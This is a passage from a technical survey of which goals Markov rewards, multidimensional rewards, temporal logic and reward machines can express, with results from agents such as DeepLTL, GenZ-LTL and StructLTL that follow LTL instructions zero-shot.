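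The test runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows as a power of the problem's size instead of exponentially. That size includes the task, though, and a full ranking of policies can be enormous. Alice must also know the transition probabilities and be able to use any numbers as rewards. If she can use only a fixed list of numbers, such as 0 and 1, the general problem becomes NP-hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem.

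Another of their results, which matters more for human-like goals, is that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A person who decides to tidy up has a goal that makes sense in any house, but Alice may need a different reward function for each one.

The researchers measured how common inexpressible tasks are by applying the test to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each data point and varied six things, including the number of states, the discount factor and how much the good policies differed from one another. In nearly every condition, some tasks were inexpressible. The share of expressible tasks fell as the good policies became less alike, which fits the cleaning example. When good policies differ in many states,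 a Markov reward must also treat many mixtures of them as good.

More tasks were expressible under the looser rule. For example, if the task is to sweep at least one room, only MM is bad. A reward for sweeping ranks SS first, SM and MS in the middle and MM last, which satisfies the looser rule. No reward satisfies the stricter rule, because any reward that makes SS, SM and MS equally good makes MM just as good.

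These results show that inexpressible tasks also occur outside specially built examples. But they are weak evidence of how often people's goals are inexpressible, because a random set of policies has no purpose behind it. Running the test on something like the 98 bedroom games would be more informative, but would require a complete list of the bedroom's states and transition probabilities.

### When a reward exists

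Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They bring in the environment only afterwards, to determine which histories can happen. This is closer to how people think about goals, since the dinner host wants the guests fed no matter which kitchen is available.

Their first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classic theory of choice under uncertainty:

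- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

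Preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks the gambles correctly. That is already enough for a reward, provided the reward can depend on the whole history. At each step, the agent receives the amount by which the latest transition $t$ (one observation and one action) has raised the utility of the history $h$:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

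Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. Over a whole run, each intermediate utility is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. An agent that maximises total reward therefore also maximises utility. But computing this reward requires remembering everything that has happened, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it.

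For a Markov reward, they add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. For every transition $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the person is indifferent between the two gambles, and $t \cdot A$ means that $t$ happens first and A follows. In terms of utility, the condition is easier to read:

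$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

Putting the same experience in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse which one is better. Preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a Markov reward $r$ for which

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h), \qquad u(\varepsilon) = 0$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the empty history. Applying the equation repeatedly to three transitions gives $r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)r(t_3)$. This is the familiar return, except that the discount can vary from one transition to the next. The researchers have also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The mathematics is therefore settled, and the remaining disagreement is about whether goals have to meet the conditions.

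The cleaning task violates the fifth one. After sweeping the kitchen, the robot should prefer mopping the hall to sweeping it, but after mopping the kitchen, it should prefer the opposite. The robot's first action reverses its preference between the same two futures, and no $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 can do that. Once the robot's observations include what it did in the kitchen, the futures are no longer the same, and the conflict disappears. The robot doesn't have to see this record itself, because Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to a designer who observes more than the agent does and sends it rewards based on those observations.

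Other goals violate the earlier conditions. Someone who can't compare justice with mercy violates completeness, because being unable to compare them isn't the same as being indifferent between them. The foraging animal from the previous section, with its limit on average risk, violates independence. It prefers staying in the burrow to foraging every day, but prefers a coin toss between the two to staying in the burrow.

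Experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky also show people making choices that break the conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from how they behave when pursuing it. That is fair if the goal is coherent to begin with. But much of our evidence about people's goals comes from their behaviour, so it is hard to tell a coherent goal that someone pursues badly from one that was never coherent.

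### Several objectives and one number

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask the question for particular kinds of goal that designers might actually want. They begin with agents that have several reward functions, $R_1, \dots, R_k$, and some rule for trading them off. *Scalarisation* replaces these with a single reward that ranks every policy in the same order as the rule does. They proved that this is possible only if a weighted sum does the job:

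$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i R_i(s,a)$$

The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum of rewards. If two policies score the same on every objective, the rule must rank them equally, and so must the single reward. A linear function that changes only when at least one of the $k$ objectives changes must be a weighted sum of them. John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people.

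The result rules out several natural goals, apart from degenerate cases in which only one of the objectives matters:

- *Strict priorities*, also called *lexicographic* goals: be as safe as possible, and use tidiness only to break ties.
- *Worst-case goals*: make the lowest of the expected scores as high as possible.
- *Threshold goals*: reach a required level on as many objectives as possible, or reach a required level on one and then maximise another.

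A weighted sum fails to capture a strict priority for safety over tidiness because, however heavily it weights safety, a big enough gain in tidiness makes up for a small enough loss of safety. A robot that can randomise can always make such small losses, for example by taking a dangerous shortcut one time in a million. The robot in Abel and colleagues' setting can't randomise and has finitely many policies, so there is a smallest possible loss of safety, and a large enough weight reproduces the priority exactly. A designer who knows the scale of both rewards can therefore often use a large weight instead of a strict priority.

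A single reward can't express worst-case goals, for the same reason it can't express the foraging animal's limit on risk. For example, a robot might serve two flatmates, Ann and Ben. Serving only Ann scores 1 for her and 0 for Ben, and serving only Ben does the reverse. If the robot tosses a coin at the start to decide whom to serve, each flatmate's expected score is 0.5. The coin toss is therefore the best choice by the worst-case rule, but no single reward can rank it above both other choices.

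Even a plain sum of objectives can be hard to express as a single reward if the objectives have different discount factors. Suppose an agent can earn either 2 units of reward A or 1 unit of reward B at each step, with discount factors of 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B. At the second step, A contributes $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ and B contributes 0.9, so A is better. At the third step, A contributes 0.5 and B contributes 0.81, so the agent should switch to B, even though nothing in the state has changed except the time. A University of Toronto thesis, *Leveraging Structure to Represent Tasks in Sequential Decision Making*, uses a set of basic axioms to show more generally that an agent may need a non-Markov reward to combine several Markov objectives exactly.

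### Caution, and the ability to go back

A cautious person may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this with a utility function that flattens out as the points accumulate. Skalse and Abate proved that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return that is a flattened version of the original return across all conceivable trajectories. This is because any new reward that ranks every trajectory in the same order as the old one has a return equal to the old return multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

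The theorem assumes one fixed discount factor, and that matters. Suppose an agent's points are never negative, the points themselves aren't discounted, and the person's utility for a total of $G$ points is $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, a standard formula for caution. Then a history that begins with a transition $t$ worth $r(t)$ points has utility

$$u(t\cdot h) = \big(1 - e^{-\alpha r(t)}\big) + e^{-\alpha r(t)}\,u(h)$$

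This has the form that Bowling and colleagues require, with $e^{-\alpha r(t)}$ as the discount. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the certain 5 points are worth 0.39 and the gamble is worth 0.33. A Markov reward can therefore express this kind of caution if the discount can vary. For other kinds of caution, the state would have to include the points earned so far.

Skalse and Abate also consider *modal* goals, which concern what an agent *could* do. Their main example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started, whether or not it does. Linear temporal logic can't express this either, because it describes only what actually happens. In any one known environment, a Markov reward can express a modal goal. If the pantry door locks behind the robot, a penalty for entering the pantry is enough. But in another house only the cellar door may lock, and the same reward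 would then penalize entering the wrong room. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward function expresses a modal goal in every environment, unless the goal doesn't actually depend on the environment.

They argue that writing a separate reward for each house defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents learn in places nobody has mapped. That seems right for a household robot, but less important for a machine that only ever works in one factory.

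The table combines their results with those of Bowling and colleagues to show which of these goals a single reward could express if the agent had a better memory. The answers for strict priorities, worst cases and thresholds assume that the agent can randomise and that the goal concerns expected scores.

| Goal | What goes wrong | Does adding memory to the state help? |
|---|---|---|
| One room swept, the other mopped | Breaks temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
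| Caution about the total score | Usually breaks temporal γ-indifference | Yes, if the state records the score so far |
| Strict priorities | Break continuity | No |
| Best worst case | Breaks independence | No |
| Thresholds | Break independence | No |
| Always being able to return | The right reward differs between environments | No |

### Ranking every policy, or making one policy best

Skalse and Abate get such sweeping results partly because they require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They concede that a Markov reward can always make one particular policy optimal, as long as that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The reward is 0 for the action the policy would choose and −1 for any other.

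They defend the stronger requirement on practical grounds. In robotics and other complicated settings, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies it does find. The concession is also of limited use, because to write the reward it describes, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every state, and then has little need of a goal.

Even this weaker requirement rules out some behaviour. Under a Markov reward, a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses only from the best actions in each state, in any proportion. A reward therefore can't make it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because always playing rock would be just as good.

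### Rewards with several dimensions

One response to these limits is to give the agent several reward numbers instead of one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that two are enough for the two-state task. For the cleaning robot, Miura's reward is (0, 0) for sweeping and (1, −1) for mopping, with $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy is acceptable if its discounted total is at least 2 for the first number and at least −8 for the second, which means the discounted amount of mopping must be between 2 and 8. That amount is 0 for SS, 4.74 for SM, 5.26 for MS and 10 for MM, so only the two good policies, SM and MS, pass.

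Miura proved that a reward with enough dimensions can separate any set of good deterministic policies from the bad ones, provided that no good policy behaves identically to a bad one in the states it reaches. But the proof uses up to one dimension for each bad policy, and a reward with that many dimensions is little more than a list of forbidden behaviours. The limits can also allow policies that nobody listed. A robot that tosses a coin in each room does a discounted 5 units of mopping and satisfies both limits, although it treats the two rooms alike half the time.

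### Is reward enough?

These theorems bear on a broader dispute about intelligence. It began when Silver and colleagues conjectured in *Reward is enough* that all the abilities associated with intelligence serve to maximise reward. They give the example of an agent that earns 1 point for every round pebble it collects. It might learn to navigate to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually run a pebble company. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. It discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence without separate rewards for these abilities.

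Silver and colleagues distinguish this conjecture from the reward hypothesis. The conjecture is about the abilities an agent would develop by pursuing any one of many simple goals in a rich environment, so a theorem that some goals can't be expressed as a reward doesn't refute it.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that a single reward can account for knowledge, learning, imitation and the basic use of language. But they argue that an intelligent agent usually has conflicting objectives, and that a weighted sum of those objectives can miss the best compromise. Suppose a kitchen robot has three options. Cleaning noisily scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, doing nothing scores 0 and 10, and cleaning gently scores 4 and 4. Many people would choose gentle cleaning, but no weighted sum ranks it first. If the weights add up to 1, gentle cleaning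 always scores 4, while the better of the two extremes scores at least 5. A robot that flipped a coin each night to choose between the extremes would average 5 on both objectives, but on any given night it would either make noise or leave the kitchen dirty.

Silver and colleagues said that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and cautious attitudes to risk. Skalse and Abate's theorems confirm the claim about weighted combinations but seem to contradict the one about risk. However, Silver and colleagues define an environment in a way that lets the reward depend on the whole history, and such a reward can express caution about the total score, though still not strict priorities.

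Bowling and colleagues defend the single number. They agree that vectors of rewards are more expressive, but note that the extra goals all violate at least one of the five conditions. Whether that counts against a goal depends on which condition it violates. Few people would argue for a goal that breaks transitivity, but some sensible people would hold to a rule that puts safety strictly first, even though it breaks continuity.

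Vamplew and colleagues also claim that an agent with several rewards adapts better. If it learns about cleanliness and quiet separately, it can change its behaviour almost at once when the baby falls asleep and quiet becomes more important. An agent that has seen only the combined score would have to relearn. The contrast is a little unfair, because a goal-conditioned policy trained with one reward per goal can also switch at once. Both agents benefit from information about the parts of the goal, which can come through an agent's input as well as its reward.

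Their last argument is about safety. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all the world's resources to make paperclips. They would instead give an agent several explicit objectives and let people choose the balance between them and adjust it when something goes wrong. Such an agent could also explain which trade-off led to a bad decision. They admit that this wouldn't guarantee control over a machine much more intelligent than its overseers.

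Other critics reject the conjecture more broadly. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces it to radical behaviourism and the economists' view that people maximise gain, and argues that reward maximisation fails to explain learning, language and several other abilities. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless", arguing that its supporters offer little specific evidence. Hamidi and Deacon accept Bowling and colleagues' theorem, but argue that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directedness from the pursuit of a set objective.

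The hardest objection to answer is that the conjecture is vague. Almost any ability helps to earn some reward in some environment, so it is hard to say what observation would count against the conjecture. AlphaZero learned complicated skills from a very simple reward, but it did so in games with fixed rules, and the same may not happen for every ability in less orderly surroundings.

### What a goal can mean and what it makes easy

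Abel and Ho use their distinction between a goal's form and its meaning to separate two questions about any language for goals. The first is which preferences it can express, and the second is what its form makes easy to compute or combine. The theorems in this section concern the first question. Markov reward has remained the standard largely because its form lets an algorithm work out values one step at a time.

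A more expressive goal language doesn't always support that step-by-step calculation. In Abel and Ho's comparison of goal languages, strict priorities and goals with constraints both express more than Markov reward does, but of the two, only goals with constraints support the calculation. An agent can also keep track of the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. If it still chooses by the average, its preferences stay the same, but the richer representation can help it generalise.

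People's goals show the same separation. The goals of eating out less and cooking at home more lead to nearly the same behavior. But Abel and Ho point out that the second is probably the better starting point for planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

Learning depends heavily on the form of the reward, but the theorems mostly leave this effect aside. Abel and colleagues state that they ignore how a reward shapes learning. Their one learning experiment used the small grid with the fire, where the agent slipped sideways with a probability of 0.35. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, which steer away from the fire and rely on slips to make progress. A standard algorithm quickly learned one of them from a reward that the test had constructed. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the algorithm settled on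 slightly different behaviour. The constructed reward had an advantage because the researchers had built it from the policies Alice accepted.

A Markov reward can express some goals that are still very hard to learn, as with the robot that earns nothing until the whole kitchen is clean. An agent can also learn some goals that no Markov reward expresses. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for strict priorities and for thresholds, and sketch one for modal goals. In their sketch, which they haven't implemented, the agent learns how easily it could get back to the start from each state, and its reward for the main task shrinks as returning becomes harder. They also leave open how much worse an agent would do if trained on the closest available Markov reward, which is often what a designer would most like to know.

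## Training experiments with goals written in temporal logic and automata

Adding memory to the state lets a Markov reward express more goals, but working out by hand what to remember for each new goal would be tedious. With temporal logic and automata, a person writes the goal as a formula or a small automaton, and software derives the memory and the reward from it. Researchers first trained agents on one such goal at a time, and have since trained single agents that can carry out formulas that were not in their training.

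### A coffee delivery as a formula and as a machine

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated office laid out as a grid. The agent must bring coffee to the office without breaking any ornaments. It moves one square at a time, picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee square, and delivers it by stepping on the office square. It breaks an ornament if it steps on one.

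Let $c$, $o$ and $d$ mean that the agent is at the coffee, at the office and on an ornament (a decoration). Besides "until" ($\mathsf{U}$), linear temporal logic has the operators $\mathsf{F}$ for "eventually" and $\mathsf{G}$ for "always". The task can then be written as

$$\mathsf{F}(c \wedge \mathsf{F}\,o) \wedge \mathsf{G}\,\neg d$$

At some point the agent reaches the coffee, at some later point it reaches the office, and it never steps on an ornament. The second $\mathsf{F}$ sits inside the first, which fixes the order. But the prohibition lasts forever, even after the delivery. If the agent only has to be careful until the coffee arrives, the formula is

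$$\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ \big(c \wedge (\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ o)\big)$$

An observer can confirm that the agent has satisfied the second formula at the moment of delivery, but can never confirm this for the first, which is never finished.

A reward machine for the second formula has two working states and an end:

- *No coffee yet.* If the agent reaches the coffee, the machine moves to the next state with a reward of 0. If the agent steps on an ornament, the run ends with a reward of 0.
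- *Carrying coffee.* If the agent reaches the office, the run ends with a reward of 1. If it steps on an ornament, the run ends with a reward of 0.

In all other cases the machine stays in its current state and the reward is 0. The machine's only input is the output of a labelling function, which lists after every step which of the three facts are true.

Now suppose the agent is one step from the office, and the coffee is five steps away in the opposite direction. If the agent already has the coffee, a single step earns a reward of 1. If not, it needs five steps to fetch the coffee and six to come back, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its best return is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. The square is the same in both cases, so no reward based only on squares and actions can be right for both. Adding the machine's state turns the agent's situation into a pair, such as "next to the office, carrying coffee".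 The reward then depends only on the current pair and the agent's next action, so it is Markov again. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy earns the same expected return in the original task as in the ordinary Markov decision process built from these pairs, so standard learning algorithms work without changes. The drawback is a larger set of states, since an office of 100 squares becomes 200 pairs plus an end state.

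### Letting the agent use the machine

Reinforcement learning usually treats the reward function as a black box that the agent can only sample. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that there is little reason to hide the function from the agent, because somebody had to program it and an agent with access to the program can learn faster.

One way to do this is to reuse experience. Whether a step north leads into the office doesn't depend on whether the agent has coffee. When an agent without coffee enters the office and earns nothing, the algorithm can use the machine to work out that the same step would have earned 1 with coffee, and add that imagined step to the training data. Each real step then gives a training example for every state of the machine. This requires an algorithm such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that its current policy didn't choose.

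The machine can also give the agent feedback at every step, instead of a single reward of 1 at the end, by adding the potential-based bonus that Ng and colleagues showed does not change the optimal policy. Suppose the potential is 0.9 before the agent gets the coffee, 1 while it carries the coffee and 0 at the end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each step that makes no progress gives a total reward of −0.09 before the coffee and −0.1 after it. Breaking an ornament gives −0.9 before the coffee and −1 after it, and reaching the coffee or the office gives 0.

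A third approach learns a separate skill for each stage, with a controller that picks which skill to run. This tends to be fast, but the skill for reaching coffee takes the agent to the nearest coffee square, even if another is on the way to the office.

These experiments are now several years old. In small grids and in tasks with continuous movement, Toro Icarte and colleagues found that agents with access to the reward machine needed less practice and reached better policies. Illanes, Yan and colleagues, in *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had a planning program write the machine. Given a goal such as delivering both coffee and mail in an office, the planner worked out which steps had to come first and which could come in either order. The agent had already practised skills such as "get the mail", and its controller could choose only skills that moved the machine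 forward. The agent reached good policies on new tasks after very little extra training. Standard hierarchical methods needed up to ten times as much training to match an agent that followed one fixed plan, although the fixed-plan agent soon stopped improving. The researchers supplied the planner's model of the office, including what each action required and changed.

### From one goal to any formula

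An agent trained on a single automaton learns only one goal. A goal-conditioned policy could take any temporal logic formula as input, but it is difficult to choose a representation of the goal that a neural network can use for formulas it was not trained on.

*In a Nutshell, the Human Asked for This* (León, Shanahan and Belardinelli, 2021) divides the work between a symbolic program and a network. The program breaks a formula into small tasks, such as avoiding grass until the agent reaches an axe or a sword, and passes them to the network one at a time. In one test of negation, the words "orange" and "lava" had appeared during training only in instructions to reach something, and the agent was then told to avoid orange lava. Networks generalised better than standard designs when they had a separate channel for working out the current goal from the instruction and the scene.

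In 2021 Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced LTL2Action, which feeds the whole formula to the policy. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links of a diagram, processes the formula as a tree of operators and facts. A rewriting rule removes each part of the formula as the agent completes it. Once the agent reaches the coffee, for example, $\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ (c \wedge (\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ o))$ shrinks to $\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ o$. The network still has to learn from experience what "until" and "eventually" mean. The method also can't handle goals that never end. After delivery, the version of the coffee task with the permanent prohibition shrinks to $\mathsf{G}\,\neg d$ and stays there, so the agent never earns its reward for finishing.

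DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate published in 2025, uses software to process the temporal operators so that the network does not have to. The software first converts the formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite automaton that reads an endless sequence of labels and accepts it if reading it leads to accepting states infinitely often. Each path to acceptance becomes a list of stages, each specifying the situations to reach and the situations to avoid. The policy receives the whole list. Skill Machines instead combine separately learned skills to follow the automaton.

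In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argued against giving the policy a list of stages, because a network trained on short lists does worse on long tasks, whose lists are longer than any it has seen. Their method, GenZ-LTL, also extracts stages from a Büchi automaton, but it gives the policy only the current one. Where the sensors allow it, the method simplifies the observation too. In one environment, a robot senses coloured zones with a simulated lidar, which measures distances in all directions separately for each colour. GenZ-LTL reduces these readings to two sets: distances to whatever the robot should reach now and distances to whatever it should avoid. "Reach green, avoid blue" and "reach red, avoid yellow" then become the same problem. During training, the method treats avoidance as a strict constraint, where earlier methods used an ordinary penalty. It also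 switches to a different subgoal if the current one takes too long.

On the four hardest formulas tested with the lidar robot, GenZ-LTL succeeded 98% of the time and DeepLTL 87%. On the hardest formulas in a 7-by-7 grid of letters, GenZ-LTL succeeded 95% of the time and DeepLTL 76%. The difference in safety was larger on some endless tasks. In one that combined recurring visits with a permanent prohibition, GenZ-LTL broke the prohibition in 7% of runs and DeepLTL in 39%.

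### The 2026 method, step by step

In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) returned to giving the policy the whole list, but wrote it differently. Their method, StructLTL, handles the coffee task as follows.

A standard program converts the formula into a Büchi automaton. For the coffee task, the automaton has one state before the agent gets the coffee, one after, an accepting state and a dead end for broken ornaments.

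A search lists the accepting runs, which are the paths from the current state to a cycle that contains an accepting state. Each run is one way of satisfying the formula. The coffee task has one run, and "coffee and mail, in either order" has two.

**Describe each step with short formulas.** For every step of a path, the method collects the combinations of facts that would move the automaton forward and those that would cause a harmful move. It then finds the shortest logical formula for each collection, using the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a method from circuit design. For the coffee task, the result is:

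```
step 1   reach: coffee    avoid: ornament
step 2   reach: office    avoid: ornament
```

The short formulas matter when several facts can be true together. Suppose $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are independent facts and a step requires $a$ without $c$. Four combinations qualify: $a$ alone, $a$ with $b$, $a$ with $d$, and $a$ with both $b$ and $d$. DeepLTL lists these combinations and learns a separate code for each, so its input doesn't show that all four contain $a$. StructLTL instead gives the policy the formula $a \wedge \neg c$.

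**Encode the formulas.** The algorithm always produces formulas made of clauses joined by "or", where each clause consists of facts joined by "and". The encoder mirrors that layout. If $e_{ij}$ is the learned vector for the $j$th fact in clause $i$, with an extra learned transformation when the fact is negated, the code for the whole formula is

$$z = f_{\vee}\Big(\sum_i f_{\wedge}\Big(\sum_j e_{ij}\Big)\Big)$$

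where $f_{\wedge}$ and $f_{\vee}$ are small learned functions. Sums ignore order, so "crate and vase" gets the same code as "vase and crate".

The policy focuses on the current subgoal but also takes later ones into account. An attention mechanism compares the current subgoal's encoding with the encodings of all the subgoals, takes a weighted mixture of them and adds it to the current encoding. The further a subgoal is from the current one, the more a penalty reduces its influence.

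**Choose an action.** The network combines the adjusted code with the robot's observations and outputs an action.

The agent trains on random lists of up to two steps, never on a complete LTL formula. It earns 1 for completing a list and −1 for making an "avoid" formula true. The lists start with single facts and gradually become more complicated. Given a new LTL formula, the method builds an automaton, lists the possible paths through it, and follows the one with the highest estimated chance of success. It chooses again whenever the automaton changes state. Building the automaton takes up most of the preparation time. This took about 0.4 seconds for nested tasks of up to twelve steps, but in the worst case the automaton's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

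Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) introduced the short formulas in an earlier workshop paper with the same title and tested them in a chess-like environment. That version picked formulas from a set of templates and encoded them with a graph neural network, followed by a recurrent network that processed the steps in order. The 2026 version replaced the graph network with a new encoder and the recurrent network with attention, and its experiments support both changes. Swapping a graph network back in made learning fast at first but then unstable, while swapping a recurrent network back in lowered the final success rate.

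### Success on formulas the agents never practised

Jackermeier and colleagues tested StructLTL in two simulated environments. In the first, a robot with lidar steers between eight zones in four colours, and all the green zones vanish when it enters a purple one. In the second, a warehouse, the agent carries crates and vases between two regions and a door. The positions of the robot and the zones or objects change from run to run. One warehouse formula requires the agent to pick up a crate, hold it until reaching region B, and put it down there.

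The table averages the success rates that the researchers report for each task an agent can finish. Those rates come from ten separately trained agents with 512 runs each. The warehouse result for GenZ-LTL comes from a version without the simplified observations, because the warehouse's sensors don't allow them.

| | Three zone tasks that need foresight | Five other zone tasks | Ten warehouse tasks |
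|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 33% | 59% | 41% |
| DeepLTL | 85% | 92% | 77% |
| GenZ-LTL | 55% | 96% | 75% |
| StructLTL | 93% | 96% | 93% |

StructLTL did not perform best on every task. In one warehouse task it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 93% for GenZ-LTL, and GenZ-LTL usually took fewer steps in the zone tasks. For tasks with no end, the researchers counted visits to accepting states over 1,000 steps. StructLTL averaged 646 visits and DeepLTL 563 when the task was to reach a red zone and stay there, but DeepLTL averaged more visits on one of the warehouse tasks.

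Although the agents had practised lists of at most two steps, StructLTL still had high success rates on nested tasks of up to twelve steps. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained agents on conjunctions of at most two facts and tested them on conjunctions of three. When the task was to bring a crate and a vase to region A together and put both down there, StructLTL succeeded 96% of the time, GenZ-LTL 59% and DeepLTL 4%. This is good evidence of the kind of compositional generalisation that Davidson and Gureckis ask for, since the agent combined familiar facts in a way it had never practised. The generalisation is still within one environment, and every test formula mentions only facts that the agent met in training, such as "crate" and "region A".

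### Doors that lock behind the agent

GenZ-LTL is weak in the first column of the table because its agent sees only one subgoal at a time. Suppose the office building has two coffee machines, one down the corridor and a nearer one in a kitchen whose door locks behind anyone who enters. An agent that sees only the subgoal "coffee" goes to the kitchen and can never deliver the cup. An agent that also considers the next subgoal has a reason to walk to the farther machine. Jackermeier and colleagues motivate their attention mechanism with a similar locking room, and the vanishing green zones create the same problem.

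One experiment used tasks that require a robot to visit both purple and green areas, which it can do only by visiting green first. When the formula allowed either order, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 51% of runs, about the rate expected from choosing the order at random. DeepLTL succeeded in 90% and StructLTL in 95%. On a longer formula, the success rates were 13% for GenZ-LTL, 47% for DeepLTL and 81% for StructLTL.

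Guo and colleagues acknowledge that solving subgoals greedily can miss a solution that exists, and suggest that an agent that can restart in the same environment could try the possible sequences in turn. Their claim that pursuing one subgoal at a time works better holds in the environments they used, where the zones don't move. But an agent needs to look ahead when its actions can close off later options, as they often can in a real kitchen.

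StructLTL's foresight comes only partly from the attention mechanism. When a step offers a choice, such as "purple or red", a conventional search program gives the network a separate list for each option, and the method compares their estimated chances of success. The network still has to learn that "purple, then green" usually fails.

### What each language can express

Sources seem to disagree about whether LTL or reward machines can express more. In the Oxford thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, Shao (2025) ranks reward machines below LTL because they can't specify behaviour over an infinite sequence. Toro Icarte and colleagues present reward machines as able to express properties typical of LTL, and to reward behaviour to varying degrees, which earlier languages based on LTL could not.

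For runs that end, software can turn any formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) into a finite automaton, and a reward machine can follow that automaton and give a reward of 1 if the run satisfies the formula. Reward machines can also do things that LTL can't, such as requiring a fact to hold at every second step (a standard example) or giving a reward of 3 for coffee with milk and 2 for coffee without. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it can count three cups but can't check that the agent returned as many cups as it took when there is no limit on that number.

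For runs that never end, LTL can express goals that a reward machine can't. Suppose the agent should never break an ornament, and its policy has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking one at each step. Over an endless run it is certain to break one eventually, so its probability of satisfying $\mathsf{G}\,\neg d$ is 0. A policy that never breaks one has a probability of 1. Now suppose a reward machine deducts 1 point for the first breakage, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The expected loss is about 0.00001, and it shrinks towards 0 as the chance of a breakage falls. A tiny change in the policy can therefore change the probability of satisfying the LTL goal from 0 to 1, even though it can change the discounted value only slightly. Büchi automata can capture the LTL goal with finitely many states because their definition of success covers the whole endless run.

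In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying a goal, including LTL and reward machines. For every pair, they proved whether one can produce every ranking of policies that the other can, in every environment. LTL and reward machines each produce rankings that the other can't. In an environment without chance, LTL can't rank even three deterministic policies from best to worst, because each policy either satisfies the formula or doesn't. The dodgeball game's throws can be written in LTL, but its running score can't be written as a single formula.

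Three other approaches also have something unique to offer:

- *Limit average reward* ranks policies by their average reward per step in the long run. It ignores anything that happens only at the start.
- *Regularised reinforcement learning* adds a term for how the policy spreads its choices over actions, so it can reward unpredictability.
- *Outer nonlinear Markov reward* applies a function to the expected return. It can express being satisfied with a 50% chance of success and indifferent to anything higher.

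A few languages at the top of the hierarchy can express everything that the languages below them can, but the researchers suspect that nobody can optimise them efficiently in general. They leave the trade-off between expressiveness and ease of learning for later work. The comparison also covers only policies that choose actions based on the environment's current state. In practice, an agent with a reward machine also uses the machine's state, so it can turn left in the corridor before collecting the coffee and right afterwards. Many, but not all, of the results carry over to agents with memory.

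### Why learning an LTL goal can be intractable

A formula can describe exactly what we want and still be impossible to learn with a guarantee. The usual guarantee is *probably approximately correct* learning, which requires an algorithm to produce, with high probability, a policy close to the best one after a limited amount of practice. That limit may grow with the number of states and actions and with the precision required, but it must be the same for every environment of a given size. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL goal can be learned with this guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the agent has satisfied it.

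Their explanation uses two environments that look identical. In each, the agent stands in front of two buttons, and its task is to reach the goal eventually. Pressing one button has a small probability $p$ of opening a door to the goal, and pressing the other has the same probability of dropping the agent into a pit with no way out. Otherwise, a press does nothing. The environments differ only in which button is which. An agent that keeps pressing the same button is certain to succeed if that button opens the door and certain to fail if it leads to the pit.

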